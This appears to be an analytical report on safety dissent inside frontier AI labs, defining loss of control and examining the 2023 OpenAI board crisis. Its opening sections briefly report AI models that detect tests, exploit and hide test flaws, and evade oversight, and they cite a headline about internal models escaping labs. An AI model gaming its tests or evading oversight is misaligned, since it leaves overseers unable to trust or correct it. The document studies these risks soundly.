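# Internal Safety Dissent at AI Labs and Its Effect on Deployment Pace

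## Loss of control, deployment pace and the ways an insider can object

Safety dissent at an AI company is an objection by the company's own staff, executives or directors that its AI work is too risky or too fast. Most of the known cases come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. In 2026 these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2023, insiders at these companies have objected through a board vote, resignations, internal safety reviews and public letters. Mostly they wanted the company to slow down or take more care, but it is hard to establish how often they succeeded.

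Training a model takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The company's own staff can use the model as soon as training ends, but customers usually get it later, after further testing and a decision to release it.

### What loss of control means

The gravest danger that dissenters have raised is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. Official definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety engineering paper, compares two of them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by more than 100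 experts, sets a stricter condition, that the AI must be outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The 2026 edition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording.

These wordings differ greatly. A model that ignored a stop command for an afternoon, until an engineer cut the power to its server, would arguably meet the European wording but fall well short of the Report's.

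*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts the Report's distinction between passive and active loss of control. Loss of control is passive when people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because competitors are doing the same. It is active when an AI system behaves in ways that evade or undermine human oversight.

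Loss of control begins when an AI system's operator can no longer retrain it or switch it off. People often confuse it with other AI harms that are easier to picture. A fraudster who has a chatbot write convincing emails that appear to come from a bank is misusing it, but the model is doing what its user wants. A hiring tool that marks down applicants with foreign names is biased. An AI legal assistant that invents a court case has an ordinary product fault. All three can do serious damage, but the operator can still retrain the system or switch it off.

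Loss of control is hardest to distinguish from product faults. IISD, a research institute that follows sustainable-development policy, lists the Report's three groups of risk as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as labour-market upheaval. Malfunctions include both loss of control and ordinary unreliability. An employee who complains that a model "needs more testing" may therefore mean any of several dangers, and it takes some care to find out which.

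Loss of control also differs from the other harms because it is largely a forecast. Researchers have shown that some models can tell a test from real use, and that some exploit flaws in their tests and learn to hide it. But nobody can yet say reliably how capable a model that behaves this way must be before people could no longer correct it. Two colleagues can therefore read the same test results and disagree in good faith about whether to delay the next model.

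### OpenAI's legal structure in 2023

Many of the best-documented disputes took place at OpenAI, where a few people had an unusual legal right to act on fears of losing control of AI.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It raised $130.5 million from donors, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit organisations and former OpenAI employees. That was far too little for the computing its researchers wanted, so in March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees all signed agreements that put the company's duty to its Charter ahead of their own financial stakes.

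In its Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

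OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented this arrangement to Congress as a safeguard in May 2023. *Not for Private Gain* reproduces his testimony, in which he said that directors had to act for the mission, that most of them were independent, and that the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The three outside directors were the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the policy researcher Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. The bylaws let a majority of four remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Mathews (2023) reported in *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* that no director could hold a financial interest in OpenAI and that the venture-capital investors had no board seats.

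Microsoft had no seat either, although it supplied most of the money. Its investment grew from an initial $1 billion to more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School. A newsletter article from the time, *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, put its holding in the for-profit subsidiary at 49 percent. Microsoft's data centres mattered more than its shares, because OpenAI trained and ran its models entirely in them. Mathews quotes a colleague's judgement that this reliance in effect gave Microsoft control that no governance document recorded.

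The board had formal authority, the legal right to decide, while Microsoft had leverage, the ability to impose consequences that decision-makers cannot ignore. Employees also had leverage if enough of them acted together, because the company could not build models without them. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as having given their boards outsized discretion to shield directors from commercial pressure.

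### Exit, voice and two further means

Few insiders sit on a board, and the standard terms for how the rest can object come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members who see an organisation getting worse can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or speak up in the hope of repairing it, which he called voice. Members who leave alert managers that something is wrong, while those who speak up can also explain what it is.

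Exit can weaken voice, because people tend to complain less when leaving is easy. Hirschman's example is a declining publicly funded school. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, and the school keeps its funding but loses the people who would have pressed it to improve. But exit can also prompt voice. In a 1993 article, Hirschman looked back at East Germany in 1989, where mass emigration helped bring people who wanted to stay into the streets to protest.

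Resignations at a frontier lab could weaken or strengthen internal dissent. A worried researcher who quietly takes a job elsewhere leaves the remaining staff slightly less worried on average. One who resigns and explains why may embolden others, though a non-disparagement agreement, in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the company, can prevent that explanation. Employees who complain also risk more than the dissatisfied customers Hirschman mostly wrote about, because the manager who hears the complaint usually has some power over their pay and prospects and may see the complaint as disloyalty.

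Hirschman's categories of exit and voice only partly cover two other ways to object. One is the formal authority already described, since a director with enough votes can act without persuading the chief executive. The other is the release review, an internal check that a model must pass before the company releases it. With a review in place, an objector no longer has to stop a launch that is already under way, because the launch cannot happen until someone approves it.

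The value of an internal safety review depends on who can overrule the reviewers and what the review covers. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit oversees safety practices across the whole company. The campaign Not for Private Gain, in its assessment of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, found that the nonprofit can halt a model's release. But that power does not necessarily cover a model used only by the company's own staff.

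### Four things a delay can delay

Deployment pace is how soon and how often a company puts more capable models into use, inside the company or in public. An objection might postpone any of four things:

- the start of a model's training;
- its use inside the company;
- its release to the public;
- the arrival of a given capability anywhere in the world.

Only the middle two items are deployment in the strict sense. Training comes before them, and the last item also depends on every other developer.

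An invented example shows how loosely the four are connected. Alder, an AI lab, plans to start training a model on 1 January, give it to its own staff on 1 April and release it on 1 July. In June the safety staff object that testing is incomplete, and the chief executive moves the release to 1 October. Birch, a rival with its own schedule, releases an equally capable model on 15 July.

| Step | Without the objection | With the objection | Delay |
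|---|---|---|---|
| Alder starts training | 1 January | 1 January | none |
| Alder's staff begin using the model | 1 April | 1 April | none |
| Alder releases the model | 1 July | 1 October | three months |
| The capability first exists anywhere | 1 April | 1 April | none |

Alder's safety staff have won a three-month delay in the model's release. The public waits only two weeks longer for a model this good, because Birch is selling one by mid-July. Meanwhile, Alder's engineers have had the model since April and have used it to help build the next one, whose training begins on schedule.

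Winning a delay can also make a model less safe. If the staff had instead won a two-month delay to the start of training, Alder could still have met its July date by cutting testing from three months to one.

Which delay matters depends on the danger. A fraudster needs access to a model, so for misuse the date of public release usually matters most. Loss of control can start before release, because a model used inside a lab may already have access to the lab's code and computers. *AISN #78*, a summer 2026 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, ran under the headline "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic". It also covered "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 staff letter whose signatories thought some companies might be close to fully automating AI research. A lab that did this could greatly speed up its own work without releasing anything.

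The letter's title refers to pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. More than 1,200 lab employees signed the letter within about a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

### When dissent counts as having slowed a company

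Dissent slowed a company only if the company took a step later than it would have if nobody had objected. The slowdown is the time between those two dates. Dissent that caused no delay, however vocal, may still have changed something else, such as the safeguards on the model.

The delay caused by dissent is hard to measure because T₀, the date on which the same release would have happened with less dissent, is not recorded, even though the actual release date is public. The nearest substitute is the company's own earlier schedule, but outsiders seldom see it, and schedules often slip for reasons unrelated to safety, such as late chips or a failed training run that has to start again.

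Even a delay that comes right after an objection may not be caused by it. For example, a bad test result might alarm both the safety staff and the chief executive. The staff object and the chief executive postpones the launch, but the delay would have been just as long if the staff had said nothing.

It is just as easy to underestimate how much dissent slows deployment. Managers who expect reviewers to object may add a month to the plan before anyone complains. The expected dissent has then slowed the company by a month, even though nobody objected in public and no deadline moved.

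The people who know most about why a product was delayed are not neutral. A company has reason to attribute the delay to caution, and a dissenter may overestimate what the protest achieved. The most useful evidence would be a dated schedule from before the objection and a record of who changed it and why. If that is missing, researchers can at least check whether rivals with no similar dispute had equally long delays over the same months.

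### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- May 2023: Altman describes OpenAI's governance safeguards to Congress.
- July 2023: OpenAI forms its superalignment team to work out how to keep AI much smarter than people under control.
- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman and names the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive.
- 19 November 2023: The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch.
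- 21 November 2023: OpenAI announces Altman's return and a new board.
- March 2024: Altman rejoins the board after an outside law firm completes its investigation.
- May 2024: OpenAI dissolves the superalignment team.
- 4 June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs publish *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
- April 2025: Opponents of OpenAI's planned restructuring publish *Not for Private Gain*.
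- 28 October 2025: OpenAI announces that its for-profit arm is now a public benefit corporation, still under the nonprofit's control.
- 3 February 2026: Bengio and colleagues publish the second International AI Safety Report.
- 28 July 2026: "Pacing the Frontier" appears with 1,134 signatories, by the count in SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).
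- Autumn 2026: Frontier labs shelve or postpone new models.

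## Whether fear of losing control of AI was behind the November 2023 firing

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, people speculated that the directors had been frightened by something the company had built. If so, the dismissal would be the best available test of whether fear of losing control of AI can slow a frontier lab, because the directors, unlike most people with that fear, had the votes to act on it. If they acted for some other reason, the dismissal is much weaker evidence about the effect of that fear, regardless of who won the fight that followed.

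Accounts of the firing tend to conflate three complaints. A director might object that the chief executive misleads the board, or that the company skips its own safety procedures, for instance by releasing a model without the required approval of an internal committee. She might also fear that the models will escape human control. One director can hold all three views, but each needs its own evidence, because a chief executive can lie to the board of a company whose products are harmless, or be open with the board while building a system that nobody will be able to shut down.

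### What the directors said in November 2023

The directors gave their reason in one sentence of the announcement, which said that after a "deliberative review process" the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", hindering its ability to carry out its responsibilities (OpenAI, 2023). They described no incident or dangerous model, though they did invoke OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all humanity. Mira Murati, whom they picked as interim chief executive, would have been an odd choice if they wanted the products stopped, because she already ran the company's research and products as well as its safety work.

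Reporters relied on unnamed sources for an explanation. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* relayed two of their stories. Bloomberg's source said that Altman and the board had disagreed about commercialisation, AI safety and the speed of development. The Information reported that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal, had told staff that Altman's behaviour undermined the board's ability to supervise AI development. Only Bloomberg's story describes a disagreement over pace, since Sutskever's reported complaint was about the board's oversight.

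Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* reports that the board sent staff a memo on the Sunday night standing by its decision. The board also replaced Murati with Emmett Shear that night. Early on 20 November, Shear (2023) posted that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that it would have been crazy to take the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

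Shear had accepted the post after a few hours' thought and knew only what other people had said about the decision. According to a news report quoted in the online discussion *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI was precipitated by letter*, he still could not get the board's detailed reasons in writing. He was also trying to calm employees and customers, which gave him a motive to play down any talk of danger. The word "specific" leaves room for a general unease about safety. The remark about commercialisation is harder to discount, because directors who had removed Altman to slow the company down are unlikely to have promised his successor that they backed selling its models.

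### The reported letter about a dangerous discovery

Within days of Altman's return, Reuters published the one story that tied the firing directly to fear of an AI discovery. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), The Express Tribune's copy of the Reuters report, cites two people who said several staff researchers had sent the board a letter warning that a powerful discovery could threaten humanity. The discovery was linked to a project called Q\*, which could solve some mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild. In the version of the story on OODA Loop, a news and analysis site, the sources listed the letter as one factor among several grievances, which also included commercialising advances before understanding the consequences.

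The claim that a letter warning of an AI breakthrough led to the firing looks doubtful. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q*. Two people familiar with the board's thinking also told The Messenger that the board never received one, and said it was unclear whether anyone had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023). Some reports said Murati had confirmed to staff that the letter led to the dismissal, but an OpenAI spokesperson said she had only told employees what the media were reporting, without commenting on whether it was true.

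The sources so far are anonymous and contradict one another. Better evidence came later, on the record. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, disputed the idea that a technical advance had frightened the board. By Sutskever's sworn account, he had wanted Altman gone since long before the letter could have arrived, so the letter isn't needed to explain the firing.

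### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever gave that account in a deposition on 1 October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and by then owned a competitor, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever sent a 52-page memo before the firing to the three outside directors, at least one of whom had asked for it. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

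On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining executives and setting them against one another. When asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered "Termination". He sent a separate memo criticising Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", which means since about November 2022 or earlier, the month ChatGPT came out. He had not acted because removal was not feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors had left for other reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported similar testimony from him at the trial. The timing of the firing therefore depended a good deal on board votes. A sudden discovery in the laboratory could have added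 urgency at the end, but it cannot have prompted the plan.

One part of the memo, headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", does touch on safety procedures. In it, Sutskever discussed a dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed to go before the DSB, an internal safety board. "Jason" was the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. All the screenshots in that part came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the board. He also said he realized "in hindsight" that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the review.

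That admission weakens the memo as proof of what Altman did, but less so as evidence of motive, because Sutskever said he had fully believed what Murati told him. He had since learned no facts that changed his view. He regretted relying on second-hand knowledge without looking further, and he called the whole process "rushed".

### What the other participants said

Toner gave the fullest account by any of the directors in the 28 May 2024 episode of The TED AI Show podcast, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright. In October 2023, when the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman, two executives told them that they could not trust him and did not think he was the right person to lead the company to AGI. The executives supported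 this with screenshots.

Toner said she could not share every example, but she gave several. The table lists them with the main charges from the memo and Murati's later testimony.

| Allegation against Altman | Who made it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched | Toner, 2024 | Candour about a release |
| He did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Toner, 2024 | Candour about money |
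| He gave the board inaccurate information about formal safety processes | Toner, 2024 | Candour about safety procedures |
| He misreported Kwon's opinion about the safety board to Murati | Sutskever's memo, 2023 | Candour about safety procedures |
| He lied to other directors in order to push Toner off the board | Toner, 2024 | Board politics |
| He set executives against one another | Sutskever's memo, 2023, and Murati, 2026 | Management |

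Two of the six allegations concern safety procedures, but none concerns a model that might escape control. The allegation about ChatGPT could arguably count as a safety matter too, since a board cannot object in advance to a launch it hears about afterwards. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication about that release. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so her testimony warrants some caution.

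When Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, the jury heard recorded testimony from Toner. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she described "a pattern of behavior" by Altman with "no one single cause", involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Altman rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest.

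Tasha McCauley, who had sat on the board since 2018, came closer to linking the dismissal with danger from AI. In the deposition that the jury watched on 7 May 2026, she described three "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries that senior leaders were bringing to the board. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) takes its headline from the same day's evidence. McCauley also testified that she increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit board still had meaningful oversight of the for-profit company, at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The reporter added the bracketed words, which are a reasonable interpretation. In her account, danger from AI made oversight increasingly important, but her complaint against Altman was still the failure of oversight.

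Murati described a management problem, testifying that Altman would tell one colleague one thing and the next "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Although she had supplied most of Sutskever's screenshots, she said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for firing him. The "catastrophic risk" she spoke of was that OpenAI would fall apart. Her evidence suggests that the executives whose complaints reached the board in October 2023 were not acting out of fear of the technology.

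The jury did not have to decide which of these accounts was right, because it found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late. Its nine members deliberated for two hours, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims on 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore does not establish that Altman was honest with the board or that the directors had misjudged him.

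The trial still offers indirect evidence. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had strayed from its mission, so they had a strong reason to present any evidence that fear of dangerous AI led to the firing. But the former directors they relied on talked mostly about honesty.

### What WilmerHale found, and the wording of it

The main evidence against a safety motive is a review by the law firm WilmerHale. A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the firm in December 2023, and it reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that the board fired Altman because of "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between them, not because of worries about "product safety or security, the pace of development", the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business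 partners.

WilmerHale's conclusion about "the pace of development" is the important one for whether dissent can slow a company. If that conclusion was right, the directors did not fire Altman to make OpenAI go slower.

WilmerHale ruled out concerns about product safety, but a director can have no complaint about any particular product and still believe that she is hearing falsehoods about how the company tests its products. Toner alleged this, and her allegation fits none of the categories WilmerHale ruled out. One category covered OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not its statements to the board. WilmerHale also found that the announcement of 17 November had accurately recounted the board's reasons, so it accepted that the directors acted because they thought Altman lacked candour. It found that they acted within their broad discretion, but that his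 conduct "did not mandate removal".

There are reasons to be cautious about the review. It was commissioned by a committee of the board formed as part of the deal for Altman's return, and OpenAI published only a summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot tell which witnesses the law firm believed or why. Bret Taylor, the new chair, then gave reporters an even shorter account of the findings, calling the affair "simply a breakdown in trust". He also credited the old directors with good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero.

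Toner and McCauley had no wish to help Altman, yet neither described the dismissal as an attempt to delay a model. The finding about the pace of development, at least, therefore does not depend on trusting OpenAI's lawyers.

### Whether candour is itself a safety matter

The best argument for calling the firing safety dissent anyway starts from the board's duty to OpenAI's mission, which required the directors to judge whether the company's technology was becoming too dangerous. The directors were part-time and unpaid, and they could not inspect the laboratories themselves. Altman was, in Toner's words, their "main source of information about the company". If they could not believe him, they could not know whether the safety processes worked or what needed to change. On this view, the firing was safety dissent if the directors expected that a model might some day be dangerous and that they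 would not hear about it in time, even if they did not think any existing model was dangerous.

Statements from the week of the firing support the directors' later account. Their announcement said that Altman's lack of candour hindered them in their responsibilities, and it defined the board's fundamental responsibility as advancing the mission and preserving the principles of the Charter. Sutskever's reported remark to staff that week about supervising AI development makes the same connection.

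David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a legal version of the argument at the trial. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion relied on those assumptions. But the reasoning does not depend on his authority, because a board that receives false reports about safety checks cannot tell safe releases from dangerous ones.

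The argument is too broad. If a chief executive padded his expenses and lied to the board about it, the directors could reason that he might also lie about dangerous models, and that they had therefore lost their oversight of safety. At a company with OpenAI's mission, any dishonesty would then count as a safety problem, and no evidence could show that a firing there had been about something else.

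One way to defend the argument is to count only falsehoods about safety procedures. That would include Toner's complaint about formal safety processes and the complaint in the memo about the safety board. It would exclude the Startup Fund, the attempt to remove Toner and the feuds between executives, which would have caused trouble even at a company that didn't work on AI.

Another test is whether the directors would have tolerated the same conduct if OpenAI's products had been harmless. Toner called it "completely unworkable" for a board to be unable to believe its chief executive, especially a board with a duty of independent oversight. That emphasis seems about right. This much distrust might have gotten Altman fired at many companies, but directors who expected the stakes to keep rising had less reason to wait. Fear about AI probably lowered their tolerance for dishonesty, but it is much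 harder to show that they would have kept Altman on without that fear.

Even when the participants did talk about AGI, they were mostly worried about who would be in charge of it. The two executives doubted that Altman was the right leader for that stage. Sutskever said in his deposition that whoever ended up in charge of AGI would very likely be someone good at power, so the choice would be like choosing "between different politicians". A person can worry about who controls AGI without fearing that nobody will be able to control it, and vice versa. The two fears are connected, though, because an untrustworthy leader may also ignore warnings that a system is getting out of control.

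### How far the episode counts as a test

The board's defeat in November 2023 does not show that a demand for delay would have failed, because the directors never made one. They replaced the chief executive, and by Shear's account they still supported selling the models. Had the dismissal held, OpenAI might have become more careful under a new leader, or it might have released its next model on the same day. A clean test would require directors to order a delay to a particular model because they feared losing control of it, and would look at whether the company obeyed and for how long.

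The episode tests the narrower question of whether a nonprofit board could use its formal authority over a frontier lab when it believed its oversight had broken down. Toner and McCauley drew a broad lesson from it in a 2024 article for The Economist, quoted by Hetzner, writing that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their experience is good evidence about how OpenAI was governed, but weaker evidence about how a company would respond to a specific, documented warning of danger.

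The directors could not sustain a dismissal over dishonesty, which everyone understands, and they may have had even less chance if they had cited a fear of losing control of AI, since a forecast is easier to dispute than a screenshot. But warning of that danger might also have won over some employees who had joined OpenAI because of its mission. The actual announcement gave them almost nothing to weigh against the loss of their chief executive. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way".

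## How OpenAI's board lost its power within five days

By Monday, 20 November, most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave, and late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back. The board kept its formal authority throughout. No investor or employee could vote a director out, and Altman could not return until the board reappointed him. But the directors had very little leverage to make his dismissal last, because OpenAI depended on its engineers, Microsoft's computers and investors' money, all of which could follow Altman wherever he went next.

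### From the dismissal to the settlement

The four directors who wanted Altman gone prepared in secret. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on Thursday, 16 November, they signed the document that dismissed him and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Murati the same night. According to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, Microsoft had no warning until Murati phoned its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Musk's side chose many of those exhibits to support his case, so they are a partial record, but the text messages among them are the best evidence of what people were thinking at the time.

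At noon on Friday, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had fired him. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. Brockman resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers. Microsoft still seemed willing to work with the new leadership, announcing that it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*).

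Nadella and other investors spent Saturday and Sunday trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The venture-capital firms Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global wanted to protect their stakes. Some investors considered writing down their holdings to zero, which would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money and seemed designed to make the directors resign. In case the talks failed, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers by Saturday evening for a new subsidiary that could house Altman and his team, ready to file when the state registry opened on Monday.

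Sutskever testified in 2025 that the directors discussed a proposal that weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed it, while the other directors were more open to it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Microsoft might have been able to block a merger anyway, because its 2019 investment had given it approval rights over mergers and changes to the company's structure, though not over the dismissal of a chief executive.

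On Sunday Murati told a board member that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear that night. Around 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask how things were going. "Directionally very bad," she replied, adding that the directors had given her all their reasons he could not be chief executive. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues to run a new AI unit.

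Employees followed with a letter on Monday, threatening to join the new Microsoft unit "imminently" unless every director resigned, Altman and Brockman returned, and the board appointed two new lead independent directors, such as the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd. Money Central reprinted the demands and the signatories' statement that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone.

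The reported number of signatures on the employees' letter rose quickly. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 out of roughly 770 employees. South China Morning Post reported more than 700, about nine in ten, and Field puts the eventual number above 750. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. According to Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, one of the venture-capital firms had helped draft the letter.

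Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. At the 2026 trial, he said he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). After he changed sides, only three outside directors still supported the dismissal.

On Tuesday the bargaining turned to who would sit on a new board, and Altman discussed candidates in a text thread with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. A later GeekWire article on the unredacted thread shows that Microsoft screened the candidates closely. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Smith thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was too "mercurial"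 to be worth the risk. Altman accepted Summers anyway. He wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether the Microsoft executives could accept it.

OpenAI announced the settlement late that night. Meyer (2023) reported in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday, 22 November, though he faced an internal investigation. Taylor and Summers joined Adam D'Angelo on a board of three. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

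The old directors won some concessions in return for signing. D'Angelo stayed, although the employees had demanded that all the directors resign. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back immediately, and Altman had to accept the investigation. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion of candidates and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's views, and Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. Both statements are accurate about formal authority, but the old directors were choosing their successors under the threat of losing nearly the whole company, from a list that Altman had first cleared with his largest investor.

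### How the work could have moved to Microsoft

After his dismissal, Altman still had his colleagues' trust and his friends among the investors. The directors could not order employees to stay, and California law generally does not let employers stop staff from joining a competitor. They also could not rely on OpenAI's computers in a fight with Microsoft, which owned them.

In return for its $13 billion, Microsoft had also received OpenAI's know-how and a licence to build commercial products from OpenAI's models, Piedmont Exedra reports. If OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would have kept much of what it needed to carry on. "It all just doesn't disappear," Nadella testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. A new lab at Microsoft would have had most of OpenAI's people, the computers they were used to and a licence to the models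 they had built, while the nonprofit's directors would have kept their authority over a company with hardly any staff.

Other companies wanted OpenAI's staff as well. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Nadella said he had worried about people leaving for Google or Musk's company xAI. Murati texted him on Monday morning, urging him to show his support publicly so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

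Moving to Microsoft would surely have delayed some projects by weeks or months, because hundreds of people would have needed contracts, access to computers and time to rebuild their tools. A director who cared only about delay might have welcomed that. But the nonprofit would have lost all oversight of the work, because Altman would have been running the same research inside an ordinary company that answered to its shareholders.

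### What each side could gain or lose by holding out

Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale was due to close at the beginning of December, and the buyers had not yet wired the money. Shontell judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Employees who planned to sell therefore had a reason to want him back even if they thought the board's complaints were fair.

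Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match pay and replace employees' unvested shares. That was more than $30 million per employee and nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, credited the offer with that gain, which was more than twice the estimated cost.

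| Party | What it could gain by holding out | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| The board | A chief executive it trusted, and proof that the nonprofit could remove one | Most of the staff, future investment and any say over the work that moved to Microsoft |
| The staff | Altman's return, and with it the share sale | The share sale, if the board refused to give way |
| Microsoft | Altman's return under a steadier board, or failing that, OpenAI's team | About $25 billion to absorb the team, part of its investment in OpenAI, and reliable service for its customers |

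A threat to quit works only if the other side believes it. On Friday night, quitting would have meant giving up the share sale for scattered job offers or a place at a company that Altman had not yet founded. Microsoft then offered the employees the same boss and colleagues and plenty of computing power. The letter's signatories mentioned only jobs, so many may not have known how much Microsoft was prepared to pay. Even so, Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that Toner testified the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats".

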